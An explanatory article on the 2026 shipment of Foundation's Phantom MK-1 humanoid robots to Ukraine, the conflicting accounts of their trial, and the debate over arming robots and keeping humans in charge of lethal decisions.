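# Public reaction to Foundation's humanoid robots in Ukraine

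## What Foundation sent to Ukraine and what is known of the trial

In February 2026 Foundation Future Industries, a robotics company in San Francisco, sent two humanoid robots to Ukraine. Foundation designed the model, the Phantom MK-1, with military work in mind and says openly that it wants the robot to handle weapons, which is unusual for a humanoid robot. The company later called the shipment the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat zone. News media compared the robots to the killer machines of the *Terminator* films, ethicists objected, engineers doubted that a walking robot had much use at the front, and politicians in Washington asked about the company's contracts.

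Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022 and already uses a great many uncrewed machines. It launches up to 9,000 drones a day, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026), an expanded reprint of a TIME magazine article. It also uses ground robots, which are uncrewed land vehicles, usually on wheels or tracks. Alongside these, two walking robots made no military difference. Almost everything publicly known about their trial comes from interviews that Foundation's chief executive and one of his co-founders gave between March and November 2026.

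### The company and the robot

Foundation started in 2024, according to The Next Web. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, previously ran Synapse, a banking-as-a-service platform that filed for bankruptcy the same year. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* lists two other co-founders: Arjun Sethi, who heads the investment firm Tribe Capital, and Mike LeBlanc, who spent 14 years in the US Marine Corps and co-founded Cobalt Robotics. Foundation holds research contracts with the US military, and Eric Trump, a son of the US president, is an investor and adviser.

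The company unveiled the MK-1 in October 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Military Robots Deployed to Ukraine for Battlefield Testing*. Miller's Newsweek article *Ultimate Warrior?* (2025) describes a steel and plastic machine that is 5 feet 9 inches (175 cm) tall, weighs 176 pounds (80 kg) and walks at nearly 4 miles an hour. It can carry up to 44 pounds (20 kg), according to NewsNation's *AI-powered soldiers*. The robot relies mostly on cameras and makes little use of lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Cycloid actuators, a type of geared motor, move its joints, and Electronics360 credited them with smooth and quiet motion.

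### Who decides when it shoots

An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Designers can keep a person involved in two ways. With a human in the loop, the machine may propose a target, but a person must approve the attack. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, either through inattention or because jamming has cut the radio link, the first kind of robot holds its fire and the second goes ahead with the attack. The Independent (Uganda) reports that some drones in Ukraine already attack with no person in the loop when communications fail.

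Foundation told Electronics360 that human operators run the Phantom and make the final decision on whether it fires, while software handles tasks such as following a path and calculating trajectories. This is close to teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, though the Phantom controls its own steps.

Reports of the trial nevertheless often used the word "autonomous". Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine* uses it, as does OECD's *Autonomous Humanoid Combat Robots Tested in Ukraine by US Startup* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary. The word is reasonable for a robot that balances and plans its steps unaided, but it misleads readers who think it means the robot picks its own targets. The two Phantoms in Ukraine were reportedly unarmed, and it is still unclear how much of their work there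 an operator steered by hand.

### Accounts of the trial

Shortly before the robots left, eWeek reported in *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* that Foundation planned to send two unarmed robots to Ukraine by the end of the month to support "military reconnaissance".

TIME then reported the shipment in March, in *March of the Machines* (Campbell, 2026). The article describes a Phantom at the company's headquarters in late February holding a revolver, a pistol, a shotgun and a replica of an M-16 rifle. It covers the shipment in one sentence, which states that two Phantoms went to Ukraine in February, "initially for frontline-reconnaissance support", in the text reprinted by The Independent (Uganda). LeBlanc, who spoke of taking Phantom to Ukraine, called the war "a complete robot war" and described dug-in troops who become targets for drones whenever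 they step outside. He therefore hoped that humanoids could bring up supplies and scout places that drones cannot reach, such as low bunkers. The article contains no information on what the two Phantoms did, how long they stayed or how close they came to the fighting.

Ukrainian media learned of this trial from the American magazine TIME. *Two humanoid soldier robots delivered to Ukraine by US company* (Levytska, 2026), in the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda, gave TIME as its source. *Ukraine Receives Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots for Testing*, from the defence news site Militarnyi, and *Humanoid Robot Soldiers Have Arrived in Ukraine*, from the state-linked outlet UNITED24 Media, both relied on what Foundation had told TIME. Ukrainian News' *Ukraine receives Phantom MK-1 humanoid robots for testing at front* also cited TIME, and its headline added that the robots "will not hold weapons yet". Some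 claims became stronger in the retelling. Levytska wrote that the Phantom can operate small arms up to M-16 rifles, whereas Campbell had described a robot brandishing a replica of one.

At the end of May, Pathak gave CNBC a fuller description, which Ukrainian media again reported second-hand. Ukrinform reported that Foundation had sent the two robots for a "pilot demonstration" with US government backing and together with Ukrainian officials, and that the tests focused on logistics in hazardous areas. Komersant Ukrainian's *Humanoid robots in the war against Russia* attributes the part about American support and Ukrainian participation to Pathak himself. eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* reports that Pathak also told CNBC the demonstrations showed the robots could pick up supplies in hazardous conditions. Soldiers now have to leave cover to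 do this. Pathak's claim came without figures such as the number of runs, the distance, the weight carried and how often the robot failed.

LeBlanc returned to the subject in a November interview with Fox News. RT en Español's *De Ucrania a Israel* (2026), from a Russian state outlet with its own interest in the war, reported his remark that the units in Ukraine were simply a "test" for the wider use of humanoids. A Taiwanese report published the same day, 商傳媒's *人型機器人首登烏克蘭戰場 美新創研發持槍機型引發關注* (2026), gives the same account of the robots' tasks. Ten days later Foundation had presented its next model, the Phantom MK-2, and InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) described the trial, this time as non-combat work.

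| Date (2026) | Account | Original source | Task of the robots in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shipment | eWeek | An earlier press report | Military reconnaissance (planned) |
| March | Campbell | TIME's own reporting | Frontline reconnaissance support, "initially" |
| End of May | Ukrinform | CNBC | Logistics in hazardous areas |
| 14 November | RT en Español | Fox News | Loading ammunition, manual labour, other support |
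| 24 November | InternetUA | RBC-Ukraine, citing Foundation | Non-combat logistics and reconnaissance |

These versions may be compatible. The robots may have done both jobs, as the last account has it, or the plan may have changed, which the word "initially" in TIME allows. Before and just after the shipment, the stated purpose was reconnaissance. From May onwards the company talked mainly about supplies, and the one success it has reported is a supply pickup. Nobody has reported whether the Phantoms attempted any reconnaissance, or how it went. The length of the trial is also uncertain. The phrase "pilot demonstration" earlier in the year suggests that it had finished, but at the time of the CNBC interview Vasylchuk wrote in *Ukraine is already testing humanoid robots on the front line* that prototypes were already being tested, and in November 商傳媒 still described the robots as hauling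 ammunition.

The plan was to send unarmed robots. Ukrainian reports in March repeated this, and no account describes a Phantom carrying or firing a gun in Ukraine. Pathak told Euronews in July that he expected to start testing weapon options "as early as next year", according to the Politis article *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. This suggests that Foundation had not already tested them in Ukraine.

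No Ukrainian ministry, military unit or independent observer confirms in any of these accounts where the trial took place or how it went. Pathak's "Ukrainian officials" are not identified by name or office, and the American agency that backed the tests is also unnamed. A Pentagon spokesman spoke to TIME, but only about the department's general interest in "militarized humanoid prototypes". InternetUA mentions unidentified "eyewitnesses" who thought the lessons of the trial important for future supply work. An army at war has good reasons to keep test sites secret, so the lack of confirmation is weak evidence against the company, but it means the reported results depend on the word of the firm that sells the robot.

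### The limits of the MK-1 and the changes in the MK-2

The MK-1's reported weaknesses suggest what the trial could have involved. The Next Web, drawing on CNBC, noted that the robot lacked waterproofing and had too little battery life. RBC-Ukraine reported in June that the 20 kg it can carry is too little for useful battlefield supply, that poor protection against moisture rules out wet trenches and rain, and that the battery cannot sustain long operations. Falls are another problem. During TIME's visit to headquarters, a Phantom crashed to the floor more than once, and a minor glitch can disable any of the roughly 20 motors that drive a humanoid's movements. InternetUA reported that, after the trial, the requirements for a field robot included the ability to get up by itself after a fall, sturdier joints and longer running time. If a robot can't get up, somebody has to walk out and fetch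 it, which is the kind of trip the robot is meant to spare soldiers.

A machine like this could plausibly pick up a light load and carry it a short distance in dry weather, and Pathak's claim about supply pickups is credible if it refers to this kind of task. Sustained reconnaissance at the front, outdoors at the end of a Ukrainian winter, is much less plausible given the same faults.

Reports disagree on how much the MK-1 can carry. Earlier reports gave its load as 44 pounds (about 20 kg), but in November both RT en Español and 商傳媒 gave it as about 40 kg (88 pounds). The lower figure is better supported, since NewsNation got it from its own look at the robot and the reports drawn from CNBC repeat it. The higher figure may come from a mix-up between models, because eWeek reported in June that Pathak had promised the next Phantom would carry twice as much as the existing one.

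The MK-2's expected date and specifications have changed over time. In March TIME expected it in April, with a load of 175 pounds (79 kg), waterproofing, larger battery packs and consolidated electronics to reduce the risk of short circuits. By June the date was "later this year", and RBC-Ukraine expected the new model in Ukraine for testing at the end of 2026. LeBlanc told Fox News in November that the company was close to sending it there. He described a robot 6 feet tall (183 cm) and weighing about 84 kg, able to use light and medium machine guns. The version that Foundation then presented has stronger actuators, which let it carry up to 91 kg, and is protected against rain and dust. Pathak said a simpler design had halved the cost of materials and parts. A new control system, Cortex II, learns physical tasks by watching people do them, and the company says 60 demonstrations can be enough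 for one operation. Early production should begin in early 2027.

Foundation presents these changes as lessons from field trials. InternetUA repeated this account, adding that the new model only partly solves the old one's problems. The timing suggests that Ukraine played a smaller role. Waterproofing, bigger batteries and a heavier load were already on the list that TIME published in March, only weeks after the robots had left San Francisco. Sturdier joints and the ability to get up after a fall were not on that list, so they are more likely to have come from the field trials.

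### Was it a first?

CNBC reported, and Ukrinform repeated, that Foundation called the trial "the first known deployment of humanoid robots in a combat theater". Other outlets were more careful. In March, eWeek wrote that it "could represent" the first known evaluation of a humanoid on the front lines of this war, and UNITED24 Media called it one of the first evaluations of its kind.

"Known" is the safest of them, because the claim would still hold if a competitor had quietly tested a humanoid in 2025. A single known earlier case would refute it, but none of the coverage cites one. Armies do not announce all their experiments, and Russia and China are also developing humanoids with military uses. This trial became public because Foundation told a magazine about it.

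"Deployment" is harder to defend, because in military usage it normally means that forces or equipment have gone somewhere to do a job. Foundation's own people have described two prototypes, a pilot demonstration and, in LeBlanc's word, a test. TIME's article, as reprinted by The Independent (Uganda), described front-line use as a goal, saying that Foundation "wants to get Phantoms onto the front line of combat". In the same article Colby Adcock, who runs the military AI company Scout AI, guessed that deploying humanoid soldiers into combat was "probably a couple years out". Adcock sits on the board of a rival humanoid maker, Figure AI, so he is not neutral, but his estimate fits what Foundation has described.

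Whether the robots were in a "combat zone" or "theater" depends on how broadly those terms are read. In the broad sense, all of Ukraine qualifies because the country is at war, so the claim is true of any robot sent there. Most readers probably pictured a robot within reach of enemy fire, and some retellings encouraged that reading, such as RBC-Ukraine's report of trials in "real combat conditions". The company's phrase "hazardous areas" could mean a village under shelling or a mined field well behind the lines, and there is no way to tell which without a place name.

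In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister of Ukraine, said he wanted humanoid-like robots on the battlefield within six months, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots*. He may have meant armed robots, or robots in large numbers, and two unarmed Phantoms would not have met either goal. Even so, he was describing as a goal what headlines in March had presented as having already happened.

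Foundation claims more than the evidence supports. The company took two humanoid robots, reportedly unarmed, to Ukraine during the war and says it had them fetch supplies there. Nobody has pointed to an earlier case of a company doing this in a country at war.

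## The argument over refusing to arm robots, up to February 2026 and after

In October 2022, more than a year before Foundation started, six better-known robot makers publicly pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots, meaning they would not fit them with weapons or train them to use weapons. Foundation's founders think such refusals protect nobody, and much of their case for arming robots is a response to them.

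### The pledge of October 2022

The companies shared their open letter first with Axios, which reported it on 6 October in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). The Robot Report listed the six as Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, led the group. Open Robotics develops free software that runs on many other makers' machines, and Unitree is a Chinese company.

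The six companies wrote the letter in response to videos people had posted of commercial robots they had turned into weapons. The Robot Report noted that some of those robots came from the signatories. In Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, the companies wrote that putting weapons on robots that anyone can buy and that can go where people live and work raises "new risks of harm and serious ethical issues." They feared that untrustworthy people would use such robots to threaten others or violate their civil rights.

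The companies that refused to arm robots also had a business reason. Armed robots would damage public trust in robots generally, and they hoped to sell theirs to factories and homes. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios that he was concerned about the makeshift weapons and wanted the technology to be "broadly accepted throughout society".

The companies promised not to arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support anyone else who did. They would review, "when possible", what customers intended to do, and would look for technical features that make misuse harder. They said they did not object to "existing technologies that nations and their government agencies use" for defence and law enforcement.

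Fortune (2022) took this to mean that the companies accepted armed robots used by the state and objected only to private ones. But the wording exempts only technology that states already had, and the promise about the companies' own robots makes no exception for government customers. A signatory could stay silent about the US Army's armed drones, but it would break its promise if it sold the army a humanoid with a rifle.

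It is less clear what the signatories would think of a robot designed for an army from the start. Foundation's Phantom is only partly that kind of robot. The company also leases it to businesses for about $100,000 a year, according to Politis, so it is close to the general-purpose machines the pledge covers.

Nothing enforces the pledge. Open Robotics admitted in Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) that its permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep its software out of weapons. It could withhold only its own expertise and labour. Some important companies also stayed out. Fortune pointed to Tesla, which had shown a prototype of its Optimus humanoid a week earlier, and to Ghost Robotics, whose robots patrol the US-Mexico border. PAL Robotics joined later and went further than the original six, rejecting any military use of robots.

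The limits of a voluntary promise soon became clear. A 1 December update to Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) mentions an unnamed Chinese company that had mounted a machine gun on a robot dog designed to be dropped off by drone.

### Foundation breaks with the industry

In October 2025 NewsNation described Foundation as "breaking ranks" with the companies behind the pledge. Foundation had made no pledge itself, so it broke only with an industry norm, but its own position did change. Sacra's *Foundation's Dual-Use Humanoid Strategy*, which draws on an earlier interview with Pathak, describes the company's defence work as maintenance and logistics and states that Foundation was not talking about weaponized humanoids. It contrasts Foundation with Figure, a rival that had sworn off defence work altogether.

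Foundation moved towards defence during 2025, and at least two employees quit over it, a former employee said in *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026), by the small San Francisco news site Focal News. "Nobody was comfortable with it," the former employee said of the move into weapons. Pathak has said that the military interested him from the beginning, because he wanted to learn how to build and defend infrastructure in remote places and eventually on Mars. Both accounts can be true, since an engineer can join a company to build bases for the Pentagon without expecting to work on weapons.

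Pathak gave that explanation to the podcaster John Koetsier over Thanksgiving 2025. In *Terminator?*, Koetsier remarked that most of the military jobs Pathak had listed involved carrying, checking or building things. Pathak replied that the robots would probably pull the trigger at some point. He gave the example of a raid on a building, where the first soldier through the door doesn't know what is inside. If the first robot in is "docile", he said, the enemy will stay hidden, so it has to be "first body in and deadly". He said Foundation was already preparing its first pilot project for breaching buildings.

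LeBlanc meanwhile took the idea to people close to President Trump. According to de Boer's *SF Startup Pitches Trump on Militarizing Humanoid Robots*, LeBlanc met Rabbi Yehuda Kaploun, Trump's nominee for antisemitism envoy, in Washington to discuss robots that would guard diplomats and synagogues. He then made contacts about border patrol work. These are mostly civilian settings, the kind that worried the signatories in 2022.

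### LeBlanc and DeCosse, February 2026

The disagreement reached a wider audience in late February 2026, as the two Phantoms were due to leave for Ukraine. LeBlanc told the television station NBC Bay Area that Foundation was in active discussions with Trump administration officials about arming its robots, according to eWeek. He called them "great weapons" and compared them to a shotgun, which he said is terrifying in a criminal's hands but "could be a godsend" in a sheriff's.

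That comparison is a fair reply to part of the 2022 letter. The signatories worried about what untrustworthy people would do with armed robots, and LeBlanc's answer is to give the robots only to trustworthy people. That answer does less to address the worry about public trust, because a family deciding whether to let a robot into the house may not care who has the armed version.

LeBlanc also said that the refusal of so many competitors had "given us a clear path to deliver", and that there was "no moral debate going on in China" about robots in combat.

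NBC Bay Area put the argument to David DeCosse, who directs religious and Catholic ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics and has studied the ethics of war for 30 years. He thought that responsibility for a killing "gets diminished in a problematic way" when a robot is involved, even a programmed one. Discussing China in the Markkula Center's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Trump Admin on Arming Robots for U.S. Military*, he said that the United States has got this far by being both smart and moral about its defence, and that Americans should not want "a race to the bottom".

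Pathak attacked the refusal to arm robots most directly in August, in an interview with the Washington Post. Duncan (2026), in *Killer robots are on the horizon*, quotes him as saying that a company cannot always hold to the view that it will not weaponize robots, "because no one else shares that", and he named China and Russia. He argued that peace and prosperity come from strength, not from "getting bogged down by arbitrary lines you draw".

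Others share Foundation's position. The Times of India's *From apps to arms* places Pathak in a movement called "patriotic tech", whose supporters think technology firms have a duty to side with the state against China. They see corporate neutrality, which the 2022 pledge resembles, as a failure of that duty.

### The case for arming robots

Pathak and LeBlanc have made their case in pieces, over many interviews. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

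1. China and other rivals will build armed robots whatever American companies do.
2. Armed robots can take soldiers' place in the most dangerous jobs, and can kill more precisely than bombs.
3. A company that refuses to build them therefore prevents nothing. It only affects who has them.

On this argument, American companies should build armed robots. Foundation's leaders go further and call this a duty. The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* quotes one co-founder on the "moral imperative" to send robots to war instead of soldiers, and Pathak used the same phrase in Business Insider's *This startup wants to build an army of humanoid robot soldiers*.

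#### Will rivals build them anyway?

There is decent evidence that China could arm humanoid robots. It accounted for roughly 90% of the 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, according to Omdia research figures cited by eWeek, and Unitree alone aimed to ship up to 20,000 in 2026. A country with that much production can arm some of its robots if it chooses to, and the armed robot dog of 2022 suggests that at least one Chinese company was willing to try. America's rivals are not the only ones who want such robots. Livingstone reported that Ukraine's former defence minister wants humanoid-like robots in battle within months.

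The evidence that China is already arming humanoids is much weaker. LeBlanc's side can point mostly to commercial production and stage shows, such as the Lunar New Year broadcast in which humanoids performed martial arts and demonstrated weapon skills. NewsNation called Foundation the only known humanoid company purposely building robots for military use. If so, the American company is leading the development of military humanoids, and a Chinese official could use Foundation's own argument to justify a Chinese programme.

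LeBlanc also overstates the lack of debate in China. Unitree signed the pledge in 2022, so someone there had evidently considered the question, although one company's signature is weak evidence of what the Chinese army will do, and a pledge is easy to drop. Pathak's claim that "no one else" shares the objection is also too strong, unless he meant only governments.

Some supporters of autonomous weapons think the outcome is already settled. The Washington Examiner quotes a report in which the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, claims that no treaty, pope or Congress "will ever put this genie back in the bottle". That may prove right about autonomous weapons in general, since militaries already use highly automated ones, but it doesn't mean every army will want armed humanoids.

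#### Can robots take soldiers' place?

This is the most appealing part of the case, and it convinces some people outside the company. A roboticist familiar with Foundation, who spoke anonymously to WIRED, said that the first entry through a door is "where soldiers still die" and was surprised that armies were not already using robots for it. Other experts told WIRED that fully autonomous robot soldiers are a long way off at best. Pathak told Business Insider that humanoids might carry out complex missions, such as extracting a target, in five to ten years.

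The company's best evidence was supposed to come from Ukraine. Pathak told Business Insider that the February trial consisted solely of "supply pickup", and described hearing bombs go off during the visit. In November, however, Focal News reported that Craig Smith, a journalist who accompanied the team, said they never crossed the border. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology organisation, confirmed that there had been no demonstrations. In a later email, LeBlanc denied meaning to imply that the company had "actually delivered a demo".

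This contradiction is more serious than the lack of confirmation of the trial earlier in the year. If Smith and Brave1 are right, the company has no result from Ukraine to support its claim that its robots can spare soldiers, and the "deployment" that made it famous did not happen as most readers imagined.

Even if the robots work, saving soldiers is mainly a reason to build them, and only sometimes a reason to arm them. A robot can fetch ammunition under fire in a soldier's place without carrying a gun. Open Magazine's *Are Humanoid Robots the Future of Warfare or Just Expensive Science Fiction?*, which draws on the BBC, lists the jobs Foundation has in mind as supply pickup, reconnaissance, casualty recovery and hazard inspection. An unarmed robot could do all of them. The case for weapons depends mostly on the raid on a building, where Pathak thinks an unarmed robot would achieve little.

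Pathak also argues that humanoids could spare civilians in that situation. An army that doesn't want to risk its soldiers, he argues, now has to bomb a whole building to kill one person inside. In September he told the Wall Street Journal that humanoids could instead walk in and "go directly to the target" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*). If the choice really is between a bomb and a robot that can tell a fighter from a child, the robot is better.

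But armies have other options, such as sending soldiers, waiting or calling off the attack. A cheap robot might replace some of those too, which would add to the killing. The argument also fits poorly with the company's near-term plans. Semafor's *Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups* reported in April that Foundation wanted to move into front-line deployments where civilians are out of reach. Those deployments are a sensible start for an unreliable weapon, but they are also where precision saves the fewest civilians.

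Sháněl (2026), in *The Moral Hazard of the AI Soldier*, grants that the humane argument is compelling and that robots have a legitimate place in war. But he warns that they may make war easier to wage, since leaders hesitate to start wars partly because their own soldiers will die. Pathak expects the opposite. He told Koetsier that if the US military could show 100,000 working robots, it would "end a lot of wars before they start", much as nuclear weapons have kept the United States and Russia from fighting each other directly.

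The nuclear comparison is weak. Nuclear weapons deter because a war between two nuclear powers would destroy both. A large robot army might well frighten off a weaker enemy, but it would also give its owner less reason to hold back from attacking, because fewer of its own soldiers would die. Tangermann reported in September that Foundation had rolled out around ten robots, far too few to test the idea.

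#### Does refusing change anything?

LeBlanc's own remark about the "clear path" partly supports him, because a new company moved into the gap when Boston Dynamics and the others stepped aside. But it also shows that their refusal had an effect. If the Pentagon wants armed humanoids, it has to buy them from a two-year-old startup rather than from companies with much longer experience of walking robots. That probably means it gets them later, and gets worse ones at first. Whether the delay is good depends on what people do with the time, and on whether China uses it to get ahead.

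The signatories wrote that their commitment alone was "not enough" and asked policymakers to act. They never claimed that their promise would stop armed robots, and their concern for public trust doesn't depend on its doing so. A company that keeps guns off its robots can truthfully tell a warehouse worker or a hospital patient so, even if a competitor arms its own. But people who see a Phantom with a rifle may become warier of every humanoid, which would hurt the whole industry while Foundation gets the military contracts.

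As DeCosse's phrase "race to the bottom" suggests, the argument from China has no obvious stopping point, which may be its biggest problem. If a company should arm its robots because China will, it should also let them fire without human approval once China does, since a robot that waits for permission will be slower. Foundation says it wants to keep a person in charge of the decision to shoot, but its argument for arming robots gives it no reason to keep that limit.

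In the same month, Anthropic, a much larger company that makes the AI model Claude, refused a demand from the Trump administration. It had asked the Pentagon to guarantee that Claude would not power fully autonomous weapons, but Trump officials demanded the freedom to use it for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic had refused their ultimatum by 27 February, according to Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), and the administration branded the company a risk to national security, as Duncan reported.

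Anthropic's position was narrower than the robot makers' pledge. It objected to Claude making life-and-death decisions because, it said, Claude was not yet reliable enough, but it did not object to weapons as such. Foundation could have accepted the same limit and armed every Phantom it built, as long as a person approved each shot.

Later events give some support to both sides. OpenAI and other leading AI companies agreed to keep working with the military, so the Pentagon still had suppliers, which fits Foundation's argument. Yet OpenAI said it had secured protections against the use of its system in autonomous weapons, and Senate Democrats then tried to write limits into the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee rejected the strictest of them, but the bill required human commanders to remain responsible for the use of force. One company's refusal had helped turn a contract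 dispute into a question for Congress. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, praised Anthropic but still argued that the public should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy", which is close to what the robot makers had written in 2022.

Refusing to arm robots can also matter to employees. Duncan reported that a handful of people in the AI industry had resigned over military work, including a top robotics expert at OpenAI. According to the former employee, Foundation also lost at least two people. Companies compete hard for robotics engineers, and some of those engineers don't want to build weapons.

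### Human sign-off and its exceptions

Foundation has promised since the interviews of late 2025 that people will control its weapons, but the terms of that promise have loosened. Pathak told Koetsier that the robots would work like today's drones, "autonomous on how, but not on what". The machine would work out how to move, and a person would decide where it went and what it shot.

In the spring of 2026 he was less definite. He told Business Insider, "You probably want a human in the loop before any kind of kill action," but allowed exceptions for weapons such as an anti-drone gun or Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down rockets. He said such weapons cannot wait for a human to react because the alternative is certain death.

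These exceptions are fairly easy to defend. Michael Horowitz, a defence official under President Biden, pointed out to Duncan that the US military already relies on highly automated defences, such as ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles. A mistake may have serious consequences, but these systems target rockets and drones rather than selecting people to kill.

The BBC visited Foundation's workshop in June and found a Phantom playing with children's coloured blocks to gather training data. In *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield?*, Corbyn contrasts this scene with the menacing robot soldier she had expected. According to Open Magazine's summary of the BBC interview, Pathak maintained that humans must always control decisions to use lethal force. "Always" is stronger than "probably" and rules out the exceptions he had described a few weeks or months earlier.

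Meanwhile, Foundation moved ahead with its plan to add weapons, though the timing is hard to follow. Pathak told WIRED that the company was exploring "some kinetic things", meaning weapons, and would probably unveil something within a couple of months. In May it released a video of a Phantom loading a mortar. By July he was talking about the following year, and the headline of Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) included the answer "As early as 2027". Politis reported that, when asked about the United Nations' efforts to ban weapons that work without human control, he said he saw no reason to treat humanoids differently from armed drones and ground robots. That is reasonable as far as the robot's shape is concerned, but whether a person must approve each attack is a separate question, which also applies to drones.

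In August he widened the exception. Duncan reported that Pathak envisions giving armed robots increasing autonomy and reducing human involvement when speed is essential, for example when a robot has less than a minute to act and could save lives. This goes well beyond Iron Dome, because nearly every decision in a gunfight takes less than a minute and almost any shot at an enemy could save the life of someone on the robot's side. Read literally, the exception would cover most of the fighting for which Pathak wants armed robots. He may intend a much narrower exception, but he has not published a rule that would show it.

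Horowitz and DeCosse disagree about what happens to responsibility in such a case. Horowitz thinks it stays with the commander who decided to use force and had legal clearance, so "the last point of human responsibility changes" but does not disappear. DeCosse thinks responsibility weakens. Horowitz's account works best when the commander can predict what the machine will do, as with a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea. A humanoid is much harder to predict in an unfamiliar house with frightened people moving around.

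Ryan Gariepy founded Clearpath Robotics and brought it into an international campaign against autonomous weapons years before it signed the 2022 pledge. He doubts that the robots are reliable. "They fail in unexpected ways," he told Duncan, and he asks people whether they would let a robot handle all their email.

Sign-off is also difficult in practice because Pathak's favourite mission takes the robot inside a building, where walls weaken radio signals and an enemy may be jamming them. A robot that holds its fire whenever it loses contact would be nearly useless as the first to enter.

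## News of the deployment and the ethical objections, from March 2026

Most people who heard about the two Phantoms in March 2026 did so, directly or indirectly, through Charlie Campbell's article in TIME. It appeared online on 9 March, according to a link in prm.ua's *Ukraine received Phantom MK-1 humanoid robots for testing at the front*, and in print in the magazine's 23 March issue. Campbell also interviewed several critics of robot soldiers, whose objections extend well beyond Foundation.

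### What the TIME reporter saw

At Foundation's headquarters, Campbell saw a robot in jet black steel with a tinted visor, which he found far more frightening than an ordinary humanoid. LeBlanc told him there was "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers" and wanted the Phantom to use "any kind of weapon that a human can."

The robot held impressive guns, but the demonstration was weaker. The founders did not flinch when a Phantom crashed to the floor, according to the text reprinted by The Independent (Uganda). Prototypes often fall over, so this was not a scandal. But a duty to send robots instead of soldiers only makes sense if the robots can do the soldiers' job, and these had trouble standing up. LeBlanc partly admitted this, calling the current state of robot warfare a "flatfooted and clumsy attempt".

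### How the story changed as it spread

The TIME article took about four days to spread. On 13 March accounts on X that follow the war announced the delivery, and UNITED24 Media embedded two of their posts in its report. The same day Evertiq's *Humanoid robots and the future battlefield?* (2026) recommended a Reuters video in which Pathak talked about humanoids for surveillance and battlefield supply, so Foundation had publicity beyond TIME that week.

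Most Ukrainian headlines were restrained. Levytska and prm.ua announced a delivery and a test, and Ukrainian News said in its headline that the robots would not hold weapons yet. UNITED24 Media ran a more dramatic headline, which added that "the Battlefield May Never Be the Same", although the article was about a delivery for evaluation.

Some foreign outlets went further. The title of Defensemirror.com's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline* (2026) describes combat, but the article opens with two robots that Ukraine received for evaluation. Wilkins wrote in *Company Testing Humanoid Robot Soldiers on Frontlines of Ukraine*, for the technology site Futurism, that Foundation had sent them for "frontline reconnaissance duty". TIME was more careful, giving reconnaissance as a purpose but not saying whether the robots ever got near the front. Barrientos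 (2026) claimed in *Robot Soldiers Hit the Battlefield in Ukraine* that the two were "currently operating in Ukrainian combat zones" and called the Phantom "combat-ready". Nothing in Campbell's article supports either claim, and the falls he witnessed count against the second.

Wilkins also inferred that this was apparently the first humanoid in "any theater of combat". Campbell had reported a different claim from Foundation, that the Phantom was the first humanoid developed specifically for defence. On 17 March, eWeek published a cautious version of Wilkins's inference and quoted LeBlanc from Futurism's retelling of the TIME report. Foundation's own claim to the first known deployment appears in reports from the end of May. The claim may therefore have started in the press, although Foundation could have been making it earlier.

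Quotations changed as well. UNITED24 Media and Defensemirror.com both presented Campbell's own sentence about supply and reconnaissance as a quotation from LeBlanc. Both also credited unnamed researchers with a warning against lethal systems that "hallucinate", or confidently produce false information. In TIME the warning came from Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman. Small differences in wording suggest that somebody had translated the quotations out of English and back.

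Retellings of Campbell's report left out more of the ethical objections than of anything else. Levytska summarised them without attribution and Barrientos asked who would stand trial for a robot's war crime, but UNITED24 Media, Defensemirror.com and eWeek dealt mainly with practical risks such as breakdowns and hacking. None of these articles, nor Wilkins's, named the three critics whose arguments Campbell had reported most fully. Someone who read only the retellings would have learned that the robots might break, but much less about the objections to using robots that work.

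The Next Web later wrote that "tested in Ukraine" is not the same as "deployed in combat", and that no humanoid robot has fired a weapon in a conflict. Later reporting by Focal News said that no demonstration took place in Ukraine. If that is right, even the cautious headlines about testing were overstated.

### Why an AI incident monitor listed the case twice

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor has two entries on the same two robots, *Deployment of AI-Powered Humanoid Soldier Robots in Ukraine*, dated 13 March, and another dated 30 May. Together they look like reports of two events, or like an official body confirming the story twice.

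OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how duplicate entries arise. Software groups news articles into clusters and adds to each cluster for four days, so later articles are likely to become a separate event. CNBC's interview with Pathak at the end of May set off another round of coverage, such as Korabelov.info's *Phantom humanoids are being tested in Ukraine during the war*, which the monitor treated as a new event. A language model is supposed to catch duplicates by comparing each new entry with the ten most similar old ones, but it evidently missed this one. The Phantoms also appear in a third entry, OECD's *AI Humanoid Robots Deployed for Traffic Control and Military Logistics* (2026), together with Chinese robots directing traffic in Hangzhou.

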